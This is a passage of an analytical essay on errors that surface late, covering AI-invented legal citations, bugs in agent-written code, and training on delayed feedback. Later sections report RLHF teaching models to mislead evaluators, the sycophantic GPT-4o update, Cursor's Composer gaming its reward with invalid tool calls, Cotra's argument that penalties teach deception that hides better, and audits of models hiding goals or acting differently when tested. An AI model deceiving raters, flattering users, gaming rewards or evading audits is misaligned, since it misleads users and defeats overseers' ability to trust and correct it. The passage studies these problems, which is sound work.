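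How much these fines deter a lawyer depends on the chance of getting caught, which nobody knows. About 27% of the reported cases involve a monetary penalty. If courts caught and reported one fabricated filing in ten, and each penalty were $3,000, a fabricated filing would cost its author about $80 on average. A lawyer might save more than that by not checking the citations. The actual penalty is higher, because a few awards are very large and a public ruling can ruin a lawyer's reputation. Even so, catching more errors would probably deter lawyers more than raising a fine that few of them expect to pay.

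Courts have tied the size of penalties to what lawyers do after their errors are exposed. In *Fletcher*, the lawyer paid $2,500, and the court said it would probably have imposed less if she had been more forthcoming. In 2023 a Colorado lawyer found invented cases in his own filing before a hearing, said nothing, and then falsely blamed an intern. He was suspended for a year and a day, of which he had to serve 90 days. Such rulings give lawyers a reason to report an error quickly once they know about it, but have less effect on lawyers who never check for errors.

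Publicity about *Mata* did not prevent similar mistakes, though many people had expected it to. Willison had hoped in 2023 that the story would "inoculate" lawyers against them, and two years later called that naive. In February 2025 a federal court in Indiana wrote that "lesser sanctions have been insufficient to deter the conduct". Bloomberg Law's *More AI-Using Litigants Getting Caught Hallucinating* (2025) found that instances of lawyers and pro se litigants caught misusing AI had increased sevenfold that year. According to National Magazine, warnings and guides for lawyers have not slowed the growth in cases in Canada, and these measures leave out the companies whose products invent the citations.

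Cases might have grown faster without sanctions, so growth alone doesn't prove that sanctions have failed. A rough test is to compare lawyers with pro se litigants, who represent themselves. Most of the sanctions, ethics opinions and training courses are aimed at lawyers, so if these measures worked well, lawyers' cases should have grown much more slowly. In October 2025 Pfefferkorn counted 114 American cases involving lawyers and 160 involving pro se litigants. A year later Vaquill counted 587 and 885. Lawyers' cases had grown 5.1-fold, only slightly less than the 5.5-fold growth in pro se cases.

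The difference is in the expected direction but small. The true effect could be larger than this comparison shows if lawyers adopted AI faster than pro se litigants did, or if judges became stricter mainly with lawyers. Even so, the comparison is weak evidence that sanctions have solved much of the problem.

A sanction also comes too late to prevent errors already in other filings. Five lawyers in Pfefferkorn's sample appeared in more than one case, and courts called out one of them in four cases within 30 days. He may have filed all four sets of papers before the first ruling. Half the firms in her sample had only one lawyer and another 40% had 2 to 25, so many of these lawyers may have had no colleague to check their work. But because small firms are very common, the sample doesn't show that small firms make more errors per filing.

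### Changing the tool

AI companies could repair the products themselves. One approach, common in tools sold to lawyers, is *retrieval-augmented generation*. The software searches a legal database for documents related to the question, and a language model writes an answer from them. This should reduce the number of invented cases, because the model is given real ones, but the search may still miss the right cases or the model may misinterpret the ones it gets.

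In tests by Magesh and colleagues, now more than two years old, commercial tools of this kind gave false or unsupported answers to 17% to 33% of questions. Demir compares this with a rate of at least 58% for general-purpose models, though that figure comes from a different study. The repair probably helped, but less than sellers claimed. BeSpacific's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026) summarises a review by Charlotin, who found that most of the main sellers had overclaimed and later backtracked, at least implicitly.

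Lawyers still get into trouble with these products. In *United States v. Farris*, an April 2026 decision by the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit, a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, an AI tool from Westlaw. The court warned that the risk of errors remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers". Demir mentions another case, from October 2026, in which someone who wrote several filings admitted taking statements of law from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. These cases don't show whether the failure is less common than in 2024.

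The best evidence on how one product has changed comes from an experiment by Liu and colleagues on eight successive default models of free ChatGPT. They asked the models to draft documents similar to filings in which courts had found fabricated citations, then checked every citation in the drafts against Westlaw and CourtListener, a free archive of court decisions. They counted a citation as fabricated if the case did not exist or if the name and the reference belonged to different cases. For example, one model cited *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas* with the volume and page number of *Malcolm v. National Gypsum*.

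The fabrication rate fell sharply after GPT-3.5 but rose again with GPT-5.1, an increase very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001). These rates don't count citations of real cases that fail to support the claim, so the full share of bad citations is at least this high.

One invented case in a brief is enough to get its author into trouble. The models averaged about 11 citations per document. If each citation had the same independent chance of being fabricated, the rates would affect a document of that length as follows.

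| Default model | Fabricated citations | Documents with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 25% | 96% |
| Best GPT-4o version | 1.23% | 13% |
| GPT-5.1 | 6.57% | 53% |

Fabrications probably cluster in certain documents, which would lower the figures in the last column. But newer models write more citations per document, so the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 may be wider in practice.

The lowest fabrication rate also made fabrications harder to catch by spot-checking. A lawyer who checked ten citations from GPT-3.5 would have found a fabrication about 94% of the time, compared with only about 12% for the best GPT-4o version. With that version, he might reasonably have stopped checking, and would then have been unprepared when the rate later rose.

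Nobody seems to have published the same test on newer models. Demir's experiment, in which the right court holding was sometimes missing, includes several newer models but tests a different skill. Of its six language models, the older GPT-4o-mini did worst, choosing a wrong holding 86% of the time, and Google's newer Gemini 3.8 Flash did best, at 38%. The models ran with little or no reasoning before they answered, so they may do better with other settings.

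The fault may persist because developers train and test models in ways that reward guessing, an explanation Demir takes from Kalai and colleagues. A model that always guesses gets some answers right by luck and scores higher than one that answers "I don't know" when it is uncertain. But in a legal brief, a wrong guess is much worse than a gap.

In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson suggest that AI companies add citation checks to their free products, or have the software decline legal requests it can't handle reliably. They also want companies to monitor the rate of legal fabrications with each release. A company that did so could have noticed a rise like the one with GPT-5.1 before releasing the model to the public.

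### Adding a check before filing

Courts can set rules for filings even though they can't change the models. In late May 2026, Florida's Supreme Court amended the state's rules to require filings to include a verification that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited". Demir describes a Texas proposal under which anyone who signs a filing would represent that its citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated. The State Bar of California has proposed a duty for lawyers to verify their citations. The federal appeal court for the Fifth Circuit considered a certification rule but declined to adopt it, while the Ninth Circuit imposed a two-year certification requirement on the firm in *Lnu*.

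It is too early to tell whether Florida's rule has reduced errors. A certification might remind a lawyer to check, and it makes it harder to plead ignorance later. But it adds another promise to the one lawyers already make by signing, and the court still has to find out whether the promise is true. Pfefferkorn expects some lawyers to certify that they know AI is unreliable and still file an unchecked brief.

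A stronger rule would require some evidence of the check. Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026) mentions a proposal by Shay Elbaum that litigants attach copies of any unpublished cases they cite. This would catch people who never looked for the case, but it might not catch someone who asks a chatbot for the text. In *Mata*, ChatGPT produced the copies of the invented decisions as well as the citations.

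Free access to the law probably helps people who want to check citations, but it doesn't make anyone check them. Canada has CanLII, a free database of court decisions with generally complete coverage since 2001. One tribunal there remarked that confirming whether a case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII". The number of Canadian decisions with fictitious citations still rose from 7 in 2024 to 80 in 2025.

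Software could do the checking. Liu and colleagues built a checker that had up to 30 steps to search databases, read decisions and assess each excerpt. It was good at finding invented cases but poor at finding wrong page references.

GPT-5 found 58.2% of the errors from memory and 84.4% with search tools. Liu and colleagues examined the invented cases, mismatched names and altered quotations that it missed. About 37% of these misses happened because the model ran out of steps. It often repeated a search that had already failed. Another 31% came from problems such as stopping early or giving the answer in the wrong format. Better software could fix many of these failures without a more capable model.

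Missing data is harder to fix. About a fifth of the decisions the checkers retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers. The test also included 132 correct citations that CourtListener could not find. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as errors, and GPT-5 flagged 25.0%.

False alarms would be a bigger problem in practice than in the test, because errors were more common in the test, where about a quarter of the citations were wrong. Suppose each checker examines 1,000 citations written by GPT-5.1, of which about 66 are fabricated. If it found errors and raised false alarms at the same rates as in the test, the results would be roughly as follows.

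| Checker | Fabrications found | Fabrications missed | Correct citations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 56 | 10 | 370 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 41 | 25 | 60 |

This estimate is crude, since it treats every flagged passage as one citation, and both checkers may do better on invented cases than on the test's mix of errors. But it suggests that a court could not simply reject every filing the software flags, because only about one in eight of GPT-5's flags would be right. A lawyer could use the flags before filing to decide which citations to look up. With Claude Code, the lawyer would have about 100 citations to check instead of 1,000, but would miss more than a third of the fabrications.

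Using two different models can reduce the errors further. Demir paired a language model with a "decision model", which gives a probability for each possible answer instead of writing text. Accepting an answer only when both models agreed halved the number of wrong citations. The user had to review the other cases by hand, and some of those answers were right. The most cautious decision model rejected every option in 26.2% of the cases where one was correct.

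Liu and colleagues propose that courts screen filings automatically when they arrive. That could cut the time it takes to expose an invented case to minutes, so the author could correct the filing before an opponent had spent money on a reply. No court seems to have published results from such a system yet.

### Shorter cycles in software

Software teams have more ways to limit the damage from an error that passes review. In a *staged release*, they give a new version to a small share of users first and extend it to the rest if nothing goes wrong. Monitoring software compares failures in the new version with those in the old one. If the new version does worse, the team can restore the old one, which is called a *rollback*. This stops the failures before anyone has diagnosed them, so customers don't have to wait while engineers look for the cause.

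Staged release works best for errors that people notice quickly. In the earlier example, a slow-surfacing fault spoils one output in a thousand. A company that produces 100,000 outputs a week could release first to 1% of its users. It would then produce six or seven wrong outputs before the first expected warning, instead of about 57, but the warning would take more than six weeks instead of four days.

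Few teams would wait that long. A team that extended the release after two weeks would have only about an 11% chance of having seen a failure. If the fault instead caused crashes just as often, and monitoring always detected them at once, the chance would be about 86%. A first stage with no observed failures is therefore good evidence against crashes but very weak evidence against errors that look like normal results.

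Rollback restores the old code but doesn't recover deleted data or reverse a payment. It also gets harder with time, because other developers may have built on the faulty change, and removing it a year later could break their work. A team that discovers a fault late often has to write a new fix, which can introduce new mistakes.

Do these practices, and growing experience with coding agents, lead to fewer bugs? In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026) looked for changes over time in 489 popular Python projects. Agents' work was easier to identify than in court, because agents often leave marks such as a branch name beginning with "codex/". For each project, the researchers divided the time between the first and last agent pull requests into quarters. They then compared 2,275 merged pull requests by agents with the same number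 by people from the same projects and quarters.

The researchers searched for later commits whose messages contained words such as "bug", "fail" or "fix", then used a standard method called SZZ to identify the earlier commits that had probably introduced the problems. In all four quarters, pull requests by agents contained such commits slightly less often than those by people. The difference was statistically significant only in the last quarter, and even then it was negligible in size. The share of agents' pull requests containing such commits fell significantly between the second and third quarters.

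Mazloomzadeh and colleagues suggest that developers had learned how to use agents and review their work, and that the agents themselves had improved. In one of their examples, a reviewer early in a project made Devin revise a change several times after Devin edited a file it should have left alone. The same reviewer later merged another of Devin's changes with little discussion after it passed 13 of 15 automatic checks. Devin may have improved, or the reviewer may have become less demanding. Across all the projects, the chance that maintainers would merge an agent's pull request did not change significantly between quarters.

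The fall in bugs could also be partly an illusion, because there was less time to find faults in the later code. The researchers collected data up to 20 November 2025, and OpenAI had released Codex, which wrote most of the agents' pull requests, only that May. If a project used Codex steadily for the 28 weeks before the cut-off, and bugs took an average of eight weeks to find and fix, recorded bugs would appear to fall even if the share of faulty changes stayed the same.

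| Quarter | Average time before the cut-off | Share of bugs fixed by then |
|---|---|---|
| First | 24.5 weeks | 95% |
| Second | 17.5 weeks | 89% |
| Third | 10.5 weeks | 73% |
| Fourth | 3.5 weeks | 35% |

The code would seem to improve greatly over those 28 weeks even though it hadn't improved at all. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues discuss several weaknesses of their study but not this one. It may not explain the whole result, though, because the biggest drop in this example comes between the third and fourth quarters, and they found it between the second and third. To settle the question, they could count only the bugs fixed within a set time after each merge, such as 60 days, and leave out code newer than that.

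The comparison between agents and people has less of this problem, since both groups' work dates from the same quarters. But agents often worked on documentation and other well-defined tasks, which may produce fewer bugs, and the researchers did not match the two groups by task. In an earlier test of the SZZ software they used, only 39% of the commits it flagged had introduced a bug, and it missed a third of the commits that had introduced one. Random mistakes like these tend to make two groups look more alike. The result is therefore weak evidence against the higher rate of bug fixes that Xia and Miller found for agents' code.

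### Why the number of court cases keeps rising

The number of court cases about AI fabrications in a year depends on how many filings people write with AI, what share of those are filed with fabrications in them, and what share of the fabrications a court catches and mentions in a decision. Cases involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and an increase in any of the three could have caused this.

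The easiest explanation to test is that models began making more errors per use. GPT-5.1 fabricated at 5.3 times the rate of the best GPT-4o version, well short of the fifteenfold increase, and OpenAI released it in November 2025, too late to affect many of that year's decisions. Less reliable models are therefore unlikely to explain most of the increase. But the share of filings with fabrications also depends on how carefully lawyers check, and the experiment can't show whether they became more careless.

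More checking can't fully explain the rise in fabricated citations. Such citations were rare before chatbots, although Liu and colleagues found a court discussing one in 2009. When they ran their checker on briefs from before 2022, the mistakes they report finding in the original text were typos. If lawyers had always invented cases at the present rate, opponents and judges would surely have noticed many more.

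Since 2023, however, judges have had good reason to look harder for fabrications and to mention those they find. The share of cases with a named AI tool has fallen, which fits this explanation. When fabrications were new, a case may have reached the database mainly because a lawyer confessed. A judge who has seen several such briefs may now recognise AI use without a confession. But lawyers may also have become less willing to confess, which would also lower the share.

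The remaining cause, wider use of AI, is probably the largest, given how quickly people have taken it up. The database can't confirm this because it doesn't include AI-assisted filings that nobody challenged. Lawyer Ex Machina mentions a proposal by Oliver Roberts to make courts report every AI-related sanction to a central office. That would give a fuller count of the errors that courts punish, but it wouldn't count the errors they miss.

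Researchers could learn more by checking a random sample of filings from each year with the same software, whether or not anyone had complained about them. More vigilant judges could not cause a rise in the errors found this way. To tell whether a rise came from more use of AI or from more errors per use, researchers would also need to know which filings lawyers had written with AI, and most lawyers have no reason to disclose that.

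## Training models on later outcomes

In the repairs described so far, people study an error and then add a court rule, rewrite a function, or add a citation check. AI developers can also turn a late failure into a *training signal*, a score that an automatic procedure uses to adjust the model so that similar outputs become less likely.

Repairing a fault requires finding out what it is, but retraining needs only a score, so it can work even when nobody knows why the model made the mistake. This helps with tendencies like inventing citations. But nobody chooses how the model changes in response. If a brief gets a low score because a reader found an invented case in it, the model may raise its score afterward by inventing fewer cases, or by inventing obscure ones that fewer readers look up.

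Developers can also use errors that surface late to train an AI reviewer. *Introducing SWE-Check* (Feng, Ling and colleagues, 2026) describes a bug detector that Cognition and a partner company trained on bugs that developers had already fixed. Each bug is traceable to the commit that introduced it, and the detector has to identify the bug from the code as it was at that commit. Its score, from 0 to 1, combines bugs found and false alarms. Before training, the detector scored 0.09 below Claude Opus 4.6 on held-out tasks of the same kind, and training closed that gap. On bugs from Cognition's own code, training narrowed the gap from 0.49 to 0.29.

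This method can teach the detector to overlook the bugs that people overlooked. If a commit contains a bug that nobody has fixed yet, the records show no bug, so the detector gets zero for that commit if it flags the bug and full marks if it reports nothing.

### How approval becomes a reward

Much of the training of chatbots relies on judgments that people make before any consequences appear. The usual method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which has four steps:

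1. The model writes two answers to the same request.
2. A human rater picks the better one, often within minutes.
3. Developers train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict the raters' choices.
4. An algorithm adjusts the first model so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model, while limiting how far it drifts from its starting point.

Nothing that happens after the rater's choice affects the score. In the made-up example of 100 outputs, the reviewer approved every correct output, 80% of the subtle errors and 5% of the conspicuous ones. Suppose developers give a model one point for each approval. Replacing a conspicuous error with a correct answer raises the expected score by 0.95, and replacing it with a subtle error raises it by 0.75. The model therefore gets 79% as much benefit from learning to make subtler errors as from learning to be right, and on a hard question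 the former may be much easier. If developers train on the reviewer's approvals, review can change which errors the model makes as well as which ones get through.

### An experiment on misleading answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this idea with human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write short programs. For the question-answering model, they tried two reward models, one trained on human judgments of such arguments and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two models. They rewarded the programming model if its program passed the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

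Thirty-five experienced readers and ten students who knew Python then judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for each question and ten minutes for each program.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
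| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only tasks that the model got wrong both before and after training. Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but people approved their work more often. Before training, a wrong program typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote. After training, some wrong programs passed all three to five of the evaluator's tests, and the code was harder to read. Evaluators spent slightly longer on these programs and still made more mistakes.

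Later work has cast doubt on how far this result applies to ordinary training. In ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll report that the training code cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. As a result, the model could seldom learn to answer correctly. The reward model was not given the passage at all, so it could score arguments only on whether they sounded plausible.

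Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model after fixing these problems and switching to a newer language model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. With the newer model and the cuts restored, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The original result therefore seems to depend on details of the set-up. They did not repeat the human evaluation or retrain the programming model, and *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, says they would be somewhat surprised if the flaws explained most of the programming result.

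In that version, Wen's team replies that such cuts are common in training software, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model because real raters don't have time to check long documents. This fairly describes some raters, but the original paper did not mention the restriction. The experiment is still evidence that training can make errors more convincing when neither the model nor the rater can find the right answer. It doesn't show how often commercial training has this effect.

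### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, is a clearer case from a commercial product. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model was noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

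Before release, OpenAI's automatic evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy among its release checks and decided to trust the users' reactions. The user trial was poorly suited to catching a model that had learned to please people in the moment, because one of its measures was thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal the company had just added to training.

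OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that the chatbot praised almost any idea and even supported delusions. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

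The exposure lag was about three days, and the repair was mostly complete within five. OpenAI could act quickly because many users complained at once and it still had the old version. If the model had given advice that people regretted only months later, few might have complained that weekend. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction in future.

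### Judging advice after the outcome

*Hindsight feedback* is a judgment of an output given after its consequences, real or simulated, have appeared. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained chatbots on simulated consequences, which avoids both the wait and the harm of letting people act on bad advice. In their shopping task, the method works as follows:

1. A customer who needs a television with an 8K screen asks a chatbot about three models. The chatbot has a list of their features, but the customer doesn't.
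2. The customer buys one of the televisions or leaves without buying.
3. A *world model*, here a language model that predicts consequences, simulates the outcome. The customer may discover, for example, that the new television is not 8K.
4. A rater compares two such conversations, knowing how each one turned out.
5. Developers train the chatbot to produce the kind of conversation that the rater prefers.

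A large language model simulated the customer, the world and the rater during training. Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to use either a chatbot trained on ratings given after the outcome or one trained on ratings given before it.

| Result with human participants | Immediate ratings | Hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
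| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Usefulness of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Participants who regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

The usefulness score was −1 if the product did not meet the customer's requirement and 0 if the customer bought nothing. A suitable product scored up to 1, and less if the customer could have bought a cheaper suitable one. A company that looked only at satisfaction measured before the outcome would have seen almost no difference between the two chatbots and slightly preferred the worse one.

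Both kinds of training covered only shopping, but the benefit extended to some other tasks. On a set of tests for invented information, the original model averaged 0.44. It averaged 0.43 after training on immediate ratings and 0.50 after training on hindsight ratings.

In the human study, buyers learned whether their product met the requirement, but people who left without buying learned nothing more. This gap is common in real feedback. If a chatbot wrongly talks a customer out of a good purchase, the customer may never find out.

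### When the simulated consequences are wrong

Liang and colleagues argue that the simulation can help even if it is inaccurate. A chatbot can raise an immediate rating by making the rater too optimistic, but it can't influence the simulated outcome that way if the world model sees only what the customer bought, not what the chatbot said. Mistakes in the simulation then make the feedback less accurate without rewarding the chatbot for being persuasive.

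One experiment tested a weaker simulator by using the small chatbot's own underlying model, Llama-2-7B, as the world model instead of one with ten times as many parameters. With one training method, average usefulness in simulated conversations was 0.18 with the large world model and 0.12 with the small one. Training on immediate ratings, without a simulator, gave −0.71. In this task, the weaker simulator was therefore only slightly worse than the stronger one and much better than none.

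But the shopping task is easy to simulate because the outcome depends mainly on whether a product has a listed feature. A court hearing would be harder. If the world model produces the same invented case as the model that wrote the brief, it may simulate a judge who accepts the citation. The rater would then reward the error with more confidence than before. As in *Mata*, the check needs an independent source, so the simulation should look up the citation in a real database. For software, running the code is better than having a model predict the result.

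A simulation also has to stop at some point, which leaves out any later consequences. Liang and colleagues add up benefits and harms over time, using a discount factor γ to make later steps count for less. If the benefit at each step lies between 0 and 1, the part after *N* simulated steps is worth at most γ^(*N*+1)/(1 − γ). With γ at 0.9, simulating 50 steps leaves out less than 0.5% of the largest possible total. With γ at 0.99, it can leave out about 60%. A simulation of a given length can therefore miss more of the total when late consequences matter more. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that long processes with several stages will need better methods.

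### Coding products that learn from use

Some companies avoid simulation by training on what real users do. Cursor, which makes a code editor, has described two such systems. One is Tab, which suggests the next edit as a programmer types. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) illustrates Tab's reward with a simple version. The reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for a suggestion is 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*), or *p* − 0.25. Making a suggestion therefore has a higher expected reward than showing nothing only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%.

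Cursor took 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version of Tab and collect the data for the next training step. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate, which probably made it less distracting. But the programmer who accepts a suggestion is also its first reviewer, so this signal can't reveal an error the programmer missed.

Cursor trains its coding agent, Composer, on somewhat later signals. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that a full training cycle takes about five hours, including tests before each release. In a comparison among users, edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28% and complaints in follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

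Whether an edit stays in the code is a stricter test than whether a user accepts it, but Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. If bugs took eight weeks on average to surface, as in the earlier made-up example, fewer than one in a thousand of those that ever surface would do so in the first hour, and about one in 270 within five hours. Training every five hours can quickly make Composer better at satisfying its users, but it misses nearly all errors that take as long to surface as those in the studies of merged code.

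Cursor also admits that Composer gamed its reward at least twice, a behavior known as *reward hacking*. To read a file or run a command, Composer has to issue a tool call in the correct format. Cursor at first discarded any example with an invalid call, so Composer learned to avoid the penalty for failure by issuing invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. In the second case, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward.

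Both tricks exploited missing feedback, because Cursor had in effect treated a discarded example, and an edit that Composer never made, as if nothing had gone wrong. Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with when real users are trying to get work done, because each attempt becomes a bug report. That seems right for failures that users notice or monitoring detects within hours. But a trick that harms users months later would not produce a bug report in time for the next cycle, or for many cycles after that.

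### What penalties leave behind

Ajeya Cotra, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that penalizing deception long after it happens may teach a capable system to avoid discovery. Her argument appears in Cold Takes' *Appendices* to a longer essay about Alex, an imaginary model that understands how its developers train it. If Alex deceives a rater and gets a high score, training immediately strengthens whatever led to the deception. Developers may discover the deception later and add a penalty, but Cotra doubts that this would always undo the effect of the earlier reward. The longer the deception goes undiscovered, the more often training may have rewarded it.

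Penalties could favour hidden failures. Suppose a model gains one extra point from a shortcut if nobody discovers it and loses ten points if somebody does. The shortcut raises the model's average score whenever the chance of discovery is below 1 in 11, or about 9%. Raising the penalty to 100 points lowers the threshold to about 1%. Harsher penalties discourage more shortcuts, but the ones that still raise the average score are the hardest to discover.

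Cotra thinks better raters have a similar effect. She imagines schoolchildren rating Alex's answers while older pupils check whether Alex was honest with the younger ones, and so on up the school. Alex would do best by satisfying the most knowledgeable people the developers could plausibly employ, and even they can be wrong. Paul Christiano's 2021 failure scenario raises the same worry about hindsight, because a system that people judge by how things look afterward may learn to control how things look.

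This objection depends on how training generalises. The calculation assumes that the model learns to distinguish shortcuts that people will find from those they won't. A penalty might instead make the model more honest in general, and the gains that Liang and colleagues found outside shopping are slight evidence of this. Bad behaviour may generalise too. According to Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic showed in 2025 that models that learned reward hacking became more broadly misaligned.

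Composer's broken tool calls are perhaps the closest practical example of what Cotra describes, because the model learned in training to avoid a penalty without doing the task any better. But they don't show that Composer understood its situation as Alex does. Cotra wrote that she could learn little from experiments on the models of 2022, because those models lacked that understanding. She said her view would shift if researchers could repeatedly predict cases where training fails to produce the behaviour that earns the highest reward.

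### Audits that stay out of training

Developers can keep some checks separate from training. Suppose a company receives 100 complaints a month and trains its model on them until only 20 arrive. If thorough audits of 1,000 random outputs found 50 errors before the training and 45 afterward, most of the drop in complaints came from users noticing fewer of the errors. The company can learn this only if it never used the audit results as a training signal. If it keeps retraining until the model passes the audit, it selects for models that pass, even if no audited example enters the training data.

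Researchers have tested such audits on deliberately flawed models. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise in which three of four teams uncovered the hidden aim of a model trained to exploit the biases of reward models and conceal that it was doing so. The result is encouraging, but the teams were looking for a fault that someone had planted.

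A method that finds planted faults may miss others. A detector that reads a model's internal activity had been almost perfect at spotting flawed programs from a model built to sabotage code. Wen and colleagues tried a similar detector on their own model, and it did little better than guessing. Audits can also fail if the model recognises them. Federico Cassano of Cursor says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that a model can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one, and behaves differently when it does.

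### Rewarding the steps instead of the result

*Process supervision* means judging each step of a model's work, as well as or instead of the final result. For a legal brief, a rater could reward the model for opening each decision it cites and checking each quotation against the text. A persuasive brief with an invented case would then score badly even if no opponent ever noticed. People don't have to wait for the error to surface, and they can use the failed step to locate the fault.

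The best evidence comes from mathematics, where Lightman and colleagues found in 2023 that a reward model trained on ratings of each step was better at picking correct solutions than one trained only on final answers. Cotra agrees that asking a model to justify its work would probably help in mathematics and physics, where people can check an argument easily. She is more doubtful about economics, policy and parts of biology, where a persuasive argument may well be wrong. Checking citations is more like checking mathematics, but judging whether a precedent supports a claim is often more like judging an argument about policy.

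A related approach is to give approval in advance. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The training is myopic because each step earns its reward immediately and gets no credit for what follows, but the overseer who approves the step considers its likely long-term effects.

A coding agent that writes tests and then writes code to pass them can gain by making the tests very easy if developers reward it for the final result. With approval in advance, the reward for the tests depends on whether the overseer thinks they are good, so the agent gains nothing from how easy they are to pass later. Farquhar and colleagues tried this method on test-driven programming, loan applications and simple grid worlds, and conclude that it can reduce reward hacking that takes several steps. These were small experimental settings, so they don't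 show how well the method would work in a product like Composer.

Liang and colleagues use hindsight feedback, which shows the rater an outcome, because they worry that a model's words will distort the rater's forecast. A model could also arrange a misleading outcome, which is why Farquhar and colleagues use advance approval and reward the model only for what the overseer expects. The better choice depends on whether the forecast or the outcome is easier to manipulate. An overseer who approves steps in advance can still miss a subtle error in a single step. If the error is found later, people can study it and change what the overseer looks for, without penalising the model because its error was discovered.

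## Failures that later feedback cannot correct

Training on later outcomes and approving steps in advance both depend on somebody finding the missed errors while there is still time to act. More generally, debugging and patching depend on four conditions. Fabricated citations and merged code meet some of these conditions better than others.

| Condition | Fabricated citations | Merged code |
|---|---|---|
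| The failure becomes visible | Often for an invented case that matters to an opponent, less often for a real case that the brief misreads | Quickly for crashes, slowly or never for wrong results that look normal |
| People can find the cause | Yes for the lawyer's routine, seldom for the AI tool, which most decisions don't name | Usually for the faulty lines, less often for why an agent wrote them |
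| People can bear or undo the harm that comes before the repair | Mostly, through corrected briefs, payment of costs and appeals | Mostly, through rollback, but not for deleted data or stolen passwords |
| The system does not change or adapt faster than people repair it | Yes for office routines, no for chatbots, since a new model can bring back an old failure | Yes for a stable program, doubtful where agents add code faster than people can read it |

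People can sometimes correct a failure when one condition is missing, if the others hold. The appeal court in *Shahid v. Esaam* never found out how two invented cases had got into a divorce order, but it could still cancel the order. Similarly, a software team can roll back a bad release before it knows the cause. Visibility is harder to do without, because people don't repair or reverse failures they haven't noticed.

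In most of these cases, a court or a company could put things right with time and money. But someone who sells a home or serves a sentence because of a wrong ruling won't get everything back on appeal. Courts and software companies have still kept working while they dealt with these errors. Researchers disagree about whether people could keep working while dealing with errors made by much more capable AI.

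### Why the method worked for software

Software once seemed a poor candidate for debugging and patching. In *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?* (1996), the computer scientist Tony Hoare wrote that in the 1970s it was reasonable to expect unreliable programs to severely limit how large software could grow. Professional programs reached customers with roughly one to ten errors per thousand lines, and any of these errors could in principle upset the whole system. The proposed remedy, which Hoare had worked on, was to prove mathematically that programs were correct.

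Hardly anyone adopted formal proof on a large scale, and the predicted collapse never came. By 1996, telephone exchanges ran on tens of millions of lines of code that received thousands of updates a year. Hoare cites an analysis of several thousand deaths linked to dependence on computers, of which only about ten were due to software errors. About twenty years later, Cook noted that systems had grown far larger and that formal proof remained uncommon.

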